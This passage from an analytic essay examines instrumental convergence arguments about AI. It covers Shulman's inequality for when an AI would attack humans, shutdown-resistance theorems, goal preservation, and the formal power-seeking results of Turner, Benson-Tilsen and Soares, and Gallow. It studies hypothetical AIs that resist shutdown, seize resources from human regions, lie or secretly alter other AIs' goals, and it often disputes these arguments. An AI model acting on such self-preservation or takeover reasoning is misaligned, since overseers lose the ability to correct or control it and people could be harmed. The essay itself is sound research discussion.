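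*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *C*,

which, as long as *S* is greater than *F*, is the same as

*p* > (*C* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI values winning at 100, cooperating at 50, and losing at 0. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 50%.

Shulman concludes that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity than Omohundro's analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. An AI that is less likely to win is less dangerous if it attacks, and it also has less reason to attack. For example, if better security cut its chance of winning from 90% to 40%, an AI that needs a 50% chance would no longer attack, provided that it judged its chances correctly. The danger would therefore fall by more than the drop in its chance of winning. An overconfident AI might attack anyway, and although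 it would probably lose, it could still do a lot of damage.

The inequality also explains his two suggestions for reducing the risk when people can't build robustly safe AIs. First, they could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to meet. If cooperating gave such a system 95 of the possible 100, it would attack only if its chance of winning exceeded 95%. Second, people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. The commitment has to be credible because an AI that expects its operators to delete it however well it behaves has little to lose. If it values cooperation at only 5, a 6% chance of winning is enough for it to attack.

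How well either suggestion works depends on what the AI wants. It may be possible to satisfy an AI that wants to run one laboratory well. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would probably gain far more by taking over everything than from any share humans could offer it. For this AI, *C* is tiny compared with *S*, so even a small chance of winning could justify an attack. Bostrom similarly argues that an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might serve human welfare while that was the best way to get more digits, but would turn on humans as soon as it expected to get more by destroying them. Tarsney, whose formal results are discussed later, also finds that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

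### Agents with no reason to stay switched on

A list of convergent subgoals can also be wrong about what is useful. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's paper as a forecast, distinguishes the weak claim that a generic AI design could end up with his drives from the strong claim that it very likely would. It finds strong evidence in his paper for the weak claim. A few strange agents that lacked a drive would refute neither claim. Gallow and Sharadin both make this point about Bostrom's thesis, which allows for exceptions. An exception matters more if someone might build such an agent, or if it reveals a missing step in the usual argument.

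The usual argument for self-preservation is that an agent can do more for its goal if it survives. This is true of a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible, but some goals need no further guidance once the agent has acted. A letter will arrive whether or not the person who posted it is still alive, and Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. An AI that only has to send one email may have nothing left to do afterwards. Surviving might let it check that the email had arrived, but it would still gain much less from survival than the chess robot would.

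Even if a goal does need attention, another agent might be better placed to provide it. The LessWrong Wiki describes two AIs that share a goal, and says the less capable one may destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. The weaker AI had reason to survive only because it wanted some capable agent to keep working toward its goal. The same page mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and another that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. These goals are odd, but an engineer might well give an AI a milder preference for using little electricity.

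Some agents would want to be shut down. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to die and who can do so immediately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that treats this case in the same way as the more familiar one, in which the agent wants to stay on. An agent faces a button that will shut it down. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability *g*. The agent can instead interfere to reduce this probability to *f*, or try to press the button itself, which raises the probability to *h*. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen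 with the button pressed.

Let *U* be the agent's expected utility if the button stays unpressed, and *P* its expected utility if someone presses it. If interfering lowers the probability of a pressing from *g* to *f*, the agent gains (*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*) by interfering. With *g* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1, *U* = 100 and *P* = 40, the gain is 24. If we swap the values of *U* and *P*, the agent loses 24 by interfering in this way, and it gains 24 by raising the probability of a pressing from 0.5 to 0.9.

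We therefore can't use the theorem to predict whether a given agent will resist shutdown until we know which outcome it prefers. Thorstad accepts that many agents plausibly think they could do more good by staying on. But Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. An agent that disliked tampering, or that had to give up something worth more than 24 to do it, might leave the button alone even though it would rather stay on.

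Another possibility is that an AI prefers to keep running but also prefers to stop if its operators ask it to. Thorstad illustrates this with his dog, who picks something up on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat the thing than not, but that doesn't determine what he prefers once his owner has asked him to drop it.

An agent may also have several final goals. Self-preservation could help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Thorstad points out that to predict whether the agent will resist shutdown, we would need to know its goals and how much weight each has. If people want to shut it down because it is about to cause a catastrophe, the conflict may be especially sharp, since the catastrophe would frustrate many goals that depend on people. An agent that cares only about paperclips has no such conflict, so the usual argument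 for self-preservation still applies to it.

### The timing problem for goal preservation

The standard argument that an agent will keep its final goals is that it judges any change by the goals it has now, as the chess robot did when someone wanted it to value checkers too. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out a stronger version, in which an agent fixated on maximising its utility function will never take an action that it can foresee would alter that function.

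The claim that an agent should never change its goal is too strong. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) imagines a paperclip maximiser kidnapped by a more powerful AI, which orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If refusing would lead to fewer paperclips, the paperclip maximiser should obey. Gallow gives an agent two buttons and the single goal of pushing the left one as many times as possible. Pushing either button makes the agent want only to push the other. The agent can't push the left button even once without changing its goal, so it should change it. Omohundro himself allows that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions. In each case, the agent still judges the change by its current goal.

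Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the argument at that point. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Bostrom and Omohundro rely only on means-rationality, because they want their conclusions to hold for agents with any ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can abandon its goal without violating means-rationality, because it never fails to take the means required by a goal it still has.

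In one of the paper's examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. Nobody had offered her any on Monday, so she hadn't failed at anything. By Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so turning down the cake didn't frustrate any goal she had.

One of several critics in an online discussion of the paper adapts another of its examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. The critic agrees that if she doesn't press it, she does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer cares about the wall. But the critic thinks she makes a mistake on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still wants a blue wall and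 knows that she has to press it to get one. On this view, an agent is means-irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, even if it later loses that goal.

The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that an agent is normally irrational if it makes sure that it will later lack the means to its end. Marian, for example, would be irrational to throw away her brushes. But the paper makes an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, since an agent that has abandoned a goal can't then fail to achieve a goal it has. The critic replies that this again treats irrationality as a failure to *achieve* a goal.

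Another critic in the discussion thinks the dispute turns on how an agent values the future. Let *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ) measure how good the state of the world at time *t* is according to the values the agent has at that time, and let *V*₀(*s*ₜ) measure how good the same state is according to the values it has now. An agent could maximise either of these:

- E[Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ)], where it judges the whole future by its present values
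- E[Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ)], where it judges each moment by the values it will have at that moment

An agent of the first kind has a reason to protect its values. If a machine can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, and would stop after one day if it changed its goal, it compares 100 paperclips with 10 and keeps its goal. An agent of the second kind needn't protect its values but, as the critic points out, it would want to give itself goals that were very easy to achieve.

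Southan replies that his argument doesn't depend on the second formula, or on the agent being too short-sighted to consider the future. He grants that preserving a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, and claims only that abandoning it isn't instrumentally irrational. He adds that he isn't predicting what an agent will do.

The critics seem to be right about the agents that Omohundro describes. If a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins this year, its ranking of outcomes today doesn't depend on whether it will still care about chess in December. A change that would make it win fewer games has lower expected utility now, so an expected-utility maximiser won't choose it without some compensating benefit. But Southan and his co-authors point out that this assumes the agent judges its whole future by its present ends. An agent could be very good at finding means to those ends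 without doing that, so we can't infer from its intelligence alone that it will protect its goals.

The second critic gives other reasons to expect AI systems to protect their values: humans roughly do this, current AIs seem to do it somewhat, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but notes that it depends on a superintelligence not being totally alien, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted an argument that would apply even if it were. Gallow proves that agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias towards preserving them, under assumptions examined in a later section.

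### What the lists leave out

A list might instead omit important subgoals. Grace suggests that all of Bostrom's categories are ways of causing an agent's goals to control more resources. An agent could do this by increasing the number of agents that share its goals, getting those agents more resources, or helping them use their resources well. This framing makes some gaps in the list easier to see.

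Bostrom's list includes keeping one's own goals but omits spreading them. An agent could also create or protect other agents that share its goals, or persuade existing agents to adopt them. For example, a paperclip maximiser might find it easier to get a thousand other AIs to adopt its goal than to build a thousand factories.

Trade gives an agent a reason to acquire things that other agents value, even if it has no use for them itself. An AI can't eat corn, but it might want a warehouse full of it if it could sell it to people. Money and social influence are especially useful because an agent can exchange them for many other things. Grace adds that trade makes others act as though they shared your values. For example, a builder who doesn't care whether you have a house will still build you one if you pay him.

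Philosophers who reasoned about convergent subgoals before Bostrom often reached similarly cooperative conclusions. Sharadin cites Immanuel Kant, who, on one common reading, argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have a reason to want a world where people are disposed to help each other. He also cites the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that there are "primary goods" any rational and reasonable person would want, whatever their idea of a good life. Rawls used this to argue that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would agree to protect certain rights. Sharadin describes these uses of the idea as optimistic because they give agents reasons to do things that most of us would welcome.

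On this reading, Kant's argument depends on the agents being limited, so it may not apply to the single dominant AI that Grace thinks Bostrom had in mind. But if she is right, Bostrom's list is a poor guide to AIs that still need human customers, suppliers and electricity. To predict what those AIs will do, we would have to compare seizing resources with buying them.

Some of the missing entries are worrying. An AI could gain social influence by being helpful and reliable or by lying, and it could spread its values by honest argument or by secretly altering the goals of other AIs. A company that watched only for theft of computing power would miss the lying and the tampering.

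### Whether costs fall as capability rises

Gallow says people have objected in conversation that a superintelligence would not face the drawbacks that hold humans back. They suggest it might acquire resources and technology so easily that it would have no reason to hesitate.

Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so saying that a superintelligence would face low costs assumes something about its desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of assuming this by reflection alone. The milk-delivering agent, for example, regards every second of delay as a cost, however intelligent it is.

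Both have a point, because the word "cost" covers different things. How much an agent minds a delay depends on its goal, but how long a theft takes and how likely it is to fail depend mostly on the agent's abilities and the security it has to defeat. In the example with the computers, suppose the AI becomes better at avoiding detection, so that *q* falls from 0.10 to 0.01. Seizing the computers now gives it a 0.792 chance of success, compared with 0.75 for trading, so it will seize them. Humans may also be less able to deter it with threats. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than people.

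But greater capability could also make the extra computers less valuable. If the AI improves until it has a 0.99 chance of success when it starts at once, the computers can add at most 0.01 to that chance, and seizing them is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.01. This limit applies only to projects that an agent can finish. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can always use more resources to make more.

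Gallow's answer is strongest when the agent's other values count against the subgoal. Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank even if he were certain to get away with it, and making him more intelligent wouldn't by itself change that. Suppose the AI in the example also objects to robbery, so that finishing the project is worth 1 to it and robbing the computers' owners subtracts *d*. Even if *q* is zero, seizing the computers is then worth only 0.80 − *d*, so the AI will prefer to trade whenever *d* is greater than 0.05, or one-twentieth of the value of finishing the project. If the owners refuse to trade, the only alternative is to start at once with a 0.60 chance of success, and *d* would have to be greater than 0.20 to prevent the robbery.

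## Counting goals: the power-seeking theorems

Comparing a subgoal with its alternatives can tell us what one agent will do. To say that most agents would do the same, we also have to define "most", because there are infinitely many possible goals, and an infinite collection has no majority until somebody chooses how to weigh its members. For example, if we list the whole numbers in order, half of them are even. If we instead put two odd numbers after each even one, the list still contains every whole number, but only a third of it is even.

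A claim about most goals therefore needs a space of goals and a way to weight them. Arbital suggested counting computer programs up to 1,000 bits long but did not attempt the count. Other researchers have proved theorems about simplified worlds, where they can specify an agent's goals and possible actions exactly.

### Taking resources from a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe made up of separate regions. At each time step, an agent divides its resources, such as energy, machines or techniques, among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and an action can use up resources or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the plan that leads to the highest total score.

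The theorems are about what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a plan for one region that returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Building solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels eventually produce more than they took. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove the following:

- Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and one of its best plans leaves it enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one of its best plans draws new resources from the region.
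- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, all of its best plans draw new resources from the region.
- This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than the region's state could ever matter to it.

They say the mathematics isn't difficult, and that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

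The example is a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose there are two regions. People live in the first, which contains 0110 and has a weight of 0. The second contains 0000 and has a weight of 1. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn two bits in the second region to turn the other two into 1s, so it scores 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits, it can turn all four bits in the second region into 1s and score 4.

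Giving the people's region some weight may not protect it. With a weight of 0.6, the agent spares the two 1s and burns the two 0s. With a weight of 2, it turns the 0s into 1s. In both cases the region no longer reads 0110, which is bad for the people if they liked it that way. Thorstad objects, in the earlier version of his paper, that human designers would presumably choose the weights and could easily give the human region a large one. A large weight wouldn't help much if the agent had the wrong goal for the region. But he is right that the theorems give no reason to expect the designers to choose badly.

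Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who think a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere. Their agent can take resources from both the asteroid belt and Earth, so it will spare Earth only if stripping the planet would use more resources than it yields. They think stripping Earth is unlikely to use more than it yields, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. They agree that the agent might trade with people, but only while trade gets it more than force would.

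The model leaves out most of the drawbacks discussed in the previous section. The agent acts in every region at once, so gathering resources in one place never takes time away from another, and a cheap lunch by definition returns at least the resources it uses. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because a single solar panel in an empty desert would count as drawing new resources from Earth. Showing that the agent would strip Earth bare requires further assumptions, like those of the bit universe.

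The theorems describe what an agent will do *if* it cares little enough about a region. They don't estimate how many agents care that little, so they don't count goals either. Thorstad says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. It is unsurprising that an AI with a similar attitude to people would treat them badly.

### Rewards and policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, try to count goals. They use Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error. A Markov decision process has a set of possible states of the world and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

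A reward function assigns a number to each state and, in this model, represents the agent's final goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Agents may care less about later rewards. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γᵗ. A reward of 1 at every step forever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), which is 2 for an impatient agent with γ = 0.5 and 10 for a more patient one with γ = 0.9.

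Turner and colleagues use visit distributions to describe what an agent can do without saying what it wants. A visit distribution records how much time a policy has the agent spend in each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 starts in one state, moves to a second and stays there. It makes 1 visit to the first state and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted visits to the second. If the reward is 0 in the first state and 3 in the second, the policy is worth 9 × 3 = 27. The set of visit distributions an agent can achieve from a given state fully describes its options there.

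### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well the agent would do on average if its goal were drawn from some distribution. They write this measure in capitals:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*∗(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for the agent's current state *s*, and *V*∗(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*. E is the average over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ) / γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

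For example, suppose an AI can either shut down, which leads to outcome A forever, or stay on and choose outcome B or C forever. We don't know its goal, so we draw the reward for each outcome at random, evenly between 0 and 1. If it shuts down, the AI gets the reward for A, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If it stays on, it gets the larger of the rewards for B and C, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. With three outcomes to choose from, its POWER would be 3/4, and with ninety-nine it would be 0.99.

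These numbers depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the AI's reward function gave 1 for A and 0 for everything else, its POWER would be 1 after shutting down and 0 after choosing to stay on. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that doesn't depend on picking one distribution.

### Reshuffling the rewards

Their solution is to start with any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling which state gets which reward. Mathematicians call each reshuffling a permutation, and the whole family of them an orbit. Suppose the three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the AI cares only about where it ends up. There are six permutations:

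| Reward for A (shut down) | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best choice | Advantage over the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on | 2 |

Staying on is best in four of the six. The count would be the same for any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0. Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many permutations favour it as oppose it. They therefore don't have to weigh one family against another, but they do count every permutation within a family equally.

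"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves two main theorems about options. It illustrates them with an agent that can enter one of two rooms and can't come back out. Each room has two positions, and the agent can move between them. In the right room it can stay in either position, but in the left room it can stay in only one and must leave the other as soon as it arrives. The agent can therefore do everything in the right room that it can do in the left, and it also has the extra option of staying in the second position. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the agent's POWER is about 0.59 in the left room and 0.67 in the right, compared with 0.50 after shutdown.

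By the first theorem, if every visit distribution available from one state has a counterpart in another, the state with the counterparts has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, or for most distributions over them. By the second, if two actions lead to separate parts of the world, and everything the agent could do after one has a counterpart after the other, the action that leaves more options is optimal for most reward functions.

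Both proofs pair up reward functions. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, then swapping the reward of each position on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes going right better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

These two theorems hold for any γ, but the counterparts have to match in timing as well as in number. Suppose the AI in the table has to spend one unrewarded step deciding between B and C. At γ = 0.5, a reward of 3 that starts one step later is worth the same as a reward of 1.5 that starts at once, so the AI shuts down whenever the reward for A is 2 or 3. Staying on is then best in only two of the six cases.

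Turner and colleagues admit that such exact matches are hard to find in practice, so they prove further results for agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. A delay makes no difference to such an agent. They show that, for any given state where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions will lead it to end up somewhere else. Markov decision processes often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most reward functions will lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Gallow's milk-delivering agent cares about every second of delay, so this result doesn't apply to agents like it.

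The result also has little to do with shutdown in particular. Turner and colleagues note that by the same reasoning, a robot will tend not to stand on one particular spot in a room forever, because there are many other places to stand. But the robot can pass through that spot and leave, whereas it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also applies the result to the video game *Pac-Man*, ignoring the usual scoring. A ghost is about to catch the player on the left, and thousands of other possible endings lie to the right. For most reward functions, going right is best. But many of those endings are also "game over" screens, which the player reaches by dying later. So the theorem predicts that the player will avoid dying now, even though the player may want to die in some particular way a few minutes later.

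### Agents that aren't optimal

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies, and an appendix by Turner and colleagues explains why this matters. Somebody could follow a policy of buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win the lottery. In one of their examples, turning right leads to three possible outcomes and turning left leads to two, but an agent could find two of the outcomes on the right only by picking exactly the correct action from an astronomical number. An agent that hasn't found them has one option on the right and two on the left, so it has more power, in any useful sense, if it goes left.

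Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the counting argument doesn't require optimal agents. It requires only that we can retarget the agent, which roughly means that whenever its goal (or some other setting) leads it to choose from a smaller set of outcomes, reshuffling that setting would lead it to choose from a larger one. An agent that always shuts down, whatever its reward function, isn't retargetable. But many others are, as the AI in the table shows:

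- An agent that chooses one of the three outcomes at random will stay on two-thirds of the time, whatever the rewards.
- An agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 2 is certain to stay on in two of the six cases, and equally likely to stay on or shut down in the other four.
- An agent that tries to get the *lowest* reward will stay on in four of the six cases, just like one that tries to get the highest.

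In the original theorems, "most" could mean as little as half. Turner and Tadepalli also strengthen this conclusion by proving that if the larger set contains *n* separate copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many permutations favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In the table, *n* is 2, and four permutations favour the larger set while two favour the smaller. If turning right led to 500 times as many outcomes as turning left, at least 500 times as many reward functions would favour turning right as would favour turning left.

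Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be easier to retarget. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing which treasures earn a reward can't make it leave. A better explorer could learn to fetch a sword from another room if the sword earned a larger reward than the key in the first one. Developers want methods they can use for many different tasks, so Turner and Tadepalli conclude that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power.

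This is a good reply to the objection to the original theorems that no real agent is optimal. But the result also holds for an agent that chooses at random, which has no goals and so can't be staying on as a means to one. It stays on more often only because two of the three outcomes require it to. The same explanation applies to the agent that wants the lowest reward. Because the count gives the same result for agents that recognise nothing, it isn't evidence that agents will recognise survival as useful and pursue it for that reason.

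### How many ways are there to shut down?

The count depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. The table treats shutdown as one outcome, but we could split it into four, since the operators might keep or erase the AI's memory and might store or recycle its hardware. There are still only two outcomes in which the AI stays on. If we assign six different rewards to these six outcomes, a form of shutdown gets the highest reward in 480 of the 720 permutations, or two-thirds of them. Most reward functions now favour shutdown, although nothing about the machine has changed.

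We could also describe the world in less detail. If we treated B and C as a single outcome called "staying on", there would be one outcome on each side, and the AI would stay on for half of reward functions. The same AI therefore stays on for two-thirds, half or a third of reward functions, depending on how we describe the world.

A description should count an option only if the agent can choose it. In the example, the operators, rather than the AI, might decide what happens to the memory and the hardware. Suppose they choose at random among the four possibilities, and the six rewards are the numbers from 1 to 6 in some order. Shutdown is worth the average of four rewards, while staying on is worth the higher of two. Staying on is better in 528 of the 720 permutations, shutting down is better in 144, and the two tie in 48. So the reversal happens only if the AI can choose the kind of shutdown.

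Turner and Tadepalli themselves describe a similar reversal. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible moves, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose she will die unless she climbs down. If we attach rewards to her first move, then for each reward function that favours climbing down, four favour something else, so most reward functions lead to her death. If we attach rewards to where she ends up, most reward functions favour climbing down, because she can reach many more places if she stays alive. They think agents that choose by final outcomes are both more worrying and more useful than agents that choose by immediate actions. That seems right, but it is a judgement about which kinds of goals matter, and we have to make it before we can count them.

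Thorstad turns this dependence into an objection with a thought experiment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that each involve some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, everything the agent could do in either of the two rooms has a counterpart there. By the second theorem, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland.

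Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then giving AI systems a Dreamland and teaching them about it is an easy way to make them safe. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, and value them about equally, then they can no longer rely on counting states, because such an agent might also treat a thousand ways of staying switched on as much the same.

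The second reply is much more plausible. People build AI systems to affect things like parcels, patients and computer code, and almost any such goal will distinguish a delivered parcel from a lost one, while few will distinguish counting 400 sheep from counting 401. This is good reason to think that real goals are more sensitive to what happens while an AI is running than to what happens in Dreamland. But the argument relies on knowing something about the goals people give AI systems, which we can't learn by reshuffling rewards.

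Turner and colleagues had already noted this limitation in a footnote, which says that their use of "most" counts every permutation equally, although some may be more likely in practice. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems don't show it. A later theorem by Krakovna and Kramar concerns trained agents in particular. Thorstad further objects that facts about reshuffled goals don't explain an agent's motives.

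### From staying on to taking over

The theorems are mainly about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe needs a reason to expect AI systems to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Even if most goals give an AI reason to avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that most give it reason to disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting.

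Thorstad thinks shutdown avoidance belongs at a later stage of the argument. If someone objects that we could just switch off an AI that tried to take over, the theorems might help explain why that could fail, but they don't explain why the AI would try to take over.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents. Thorstad considers two ways to support this. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and needs to stop people from using resources to close them off. He replies that an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake. Disempowering people might even close off some options, because it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

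The other way is to appeal to POWER itself, since the theorems show that keeping options open tends to increase it. But POWER is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might want a lot of it to save the whales. In the example with outcomes A, B and C, the AI has a POWER of 2/3 if it stays on, yet the model contains no people for it to have power over. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

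Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that takes resources from a region where people live, but they don't estimate how many goals would lead it to do so. Turner and colleagues count goals, but their general theorems don't include resources or people. We can't simply combine the two sets of theorems, because an agent that stays on may still care enough about people not to strip their region.

Shutdown avoidance matters even if Thorstad's objection is right. If a system is deleting its operators' files and stops them from switching it off, they have a serious problem even if it never seeks anything more. But that is a reason to worry about losing control of one system, and how much harm it could do would depend on the system and its goals.

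The papers presenting these theorems claim less than their titles might suggest. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli say the same about unaligned AI, and list situations where their results wouldn't apply or wouldn't be worrying. One is when the AI is aligned with human interests. For example, Turner and Tadepalli would want a mapmaking robot to keep itself from being deactivated.

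Turner and Tadepalli also warn against treating a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants. They cite a 2022 essay in which Turner argues that rewards change an AI system during training but don't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. Similarly, a dog trained with biscuits may come to like pleasing its owner, or may sit whenever it hears a packet rustle. If Turner is right, counting reward functions isn't the same as counting the goals that agents end up with. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would still produce different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. The theorems apply to trained agents' goals only if something like this is true.

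### How common, but not how strong

Counting the reward functions that favor staying on doesn't measure how much an AI would give up to stay on. In the table, staying on is best in four cases out of six, but the AI gains 1 from it in two of those cases and 2 in the other two. Suppose resisting shutdown reduced the AI's reward by 1.5, perhaps because it had to use time and computing power to evade its operators. It would then resist in only two cases out of six, and if resisting reduced its reward by more than 2, it would never resist.

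If we replace the rewards 3, 2 and 1 with 3, 2.999 and 2.998, the count is still four out of six. But the AI now gains at most 0.002 by staying on, so almost any inconvenience would outweigh that gain. The theorems treat both sets of rewards the same because they depend only on which option is better, not how much better. We also can't add a fixed penalty for resisting to the count, since reshuffling the rewards would move that penalty to other states.

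POWER does measure amounts, since it averages how well the agent can do across reward functions. But the action that leads to more POWER may not be optimal for most of those functions. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is optimal with probability 2/3. For most reward functions in that example, the first action is a detour, but it leads to a higher average because it helps a lot in the minority of cases where the agent needs the extra POWER.

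Shulman's inequality, from the previous section, compares what an AI expects from attacking people with what it expects from cooperating. To use it, we need to know how much better one outcome is than another for that particular AI. We could not work this out from learning that 90% of reward functions make staying on better than shutting down. A technician about to unplug an AI would want to know whether it would lie to her or hurt her to stop her, and an AI that only slightly prefers to stay on might do neither.

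## What an agent with random desires would choose

Turner and colleagues counted reward functions for an agent that collects a reward at every step. The philosophers Gallow and Tarsney have since asked a more general question, whether we can predict the choices of an agent that might want anything. Both grant, for the sake of argument, that we know nothing about the agent's final goals and should treat them as drawn at random. Gallow finds no support for most of Bostrom's list, while Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal.

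### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He represents its desires by a function *D* that gives a number to every "world", meaning a complete way history might go. *D*(*W*) is higher the better the world *W* satisfies Sia's desires. A world can satisfy Sia's desires even if Sia no longer exists in it, just as a person can want her children to do well after her death.

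He sets aside two doubts that he considers fair. A clever machine might not have desires at all, and training Sia for a particular task might make it likely to want to do that task. He instead draws Sia's desires in a way that meets three conditions:

- On average, we expect every world to satisfy Sia's desires equally well. He calls this average μ (mu).
- A world is as likely to be a given amount better than μ as to be the same amount worse.
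- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes any others.

Rolling a separate die for each world, and writing down the result as its value, would meet all three.

Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* acts. With ten acts, a 12% chance would be enough. He sets the threshold this low because he wants to know whether rationality favours any acts at all when we are as ignorant as possible about Sia's desires. A convergent act is more likely than some of the alternatives, but Sia may still be very unlikely to choose it.

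He doesn't draw Sia's decisions at random, because he knows of no natural way to do so. Some of his results hold for every decision Sia could face, and others depend on the example.

### Any act could be the best one

Suppose that building a second factory would give a nearby river a 70% chance of turning green, and leaving the site alone would give it a 40% chance. If Sia values a green river at 1 and any other colour at 0, building has an expected utility of 0.7 and leaving the site alone has 0.4, so Sia will build. If those values are reversed, the expected utilities are 0.3 and 0.6, so Sia won't build.

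Gallow proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first act and infinitely many favour the second. Some set of worlds must be more likely after the first act than after the second. If Sia values each of those worlds at *x*, and every other world at some smaller number *y*, it will prefer the first act. We can choose *x* and *y* in infinitely many ways, and the same reasoning applies to the second act.

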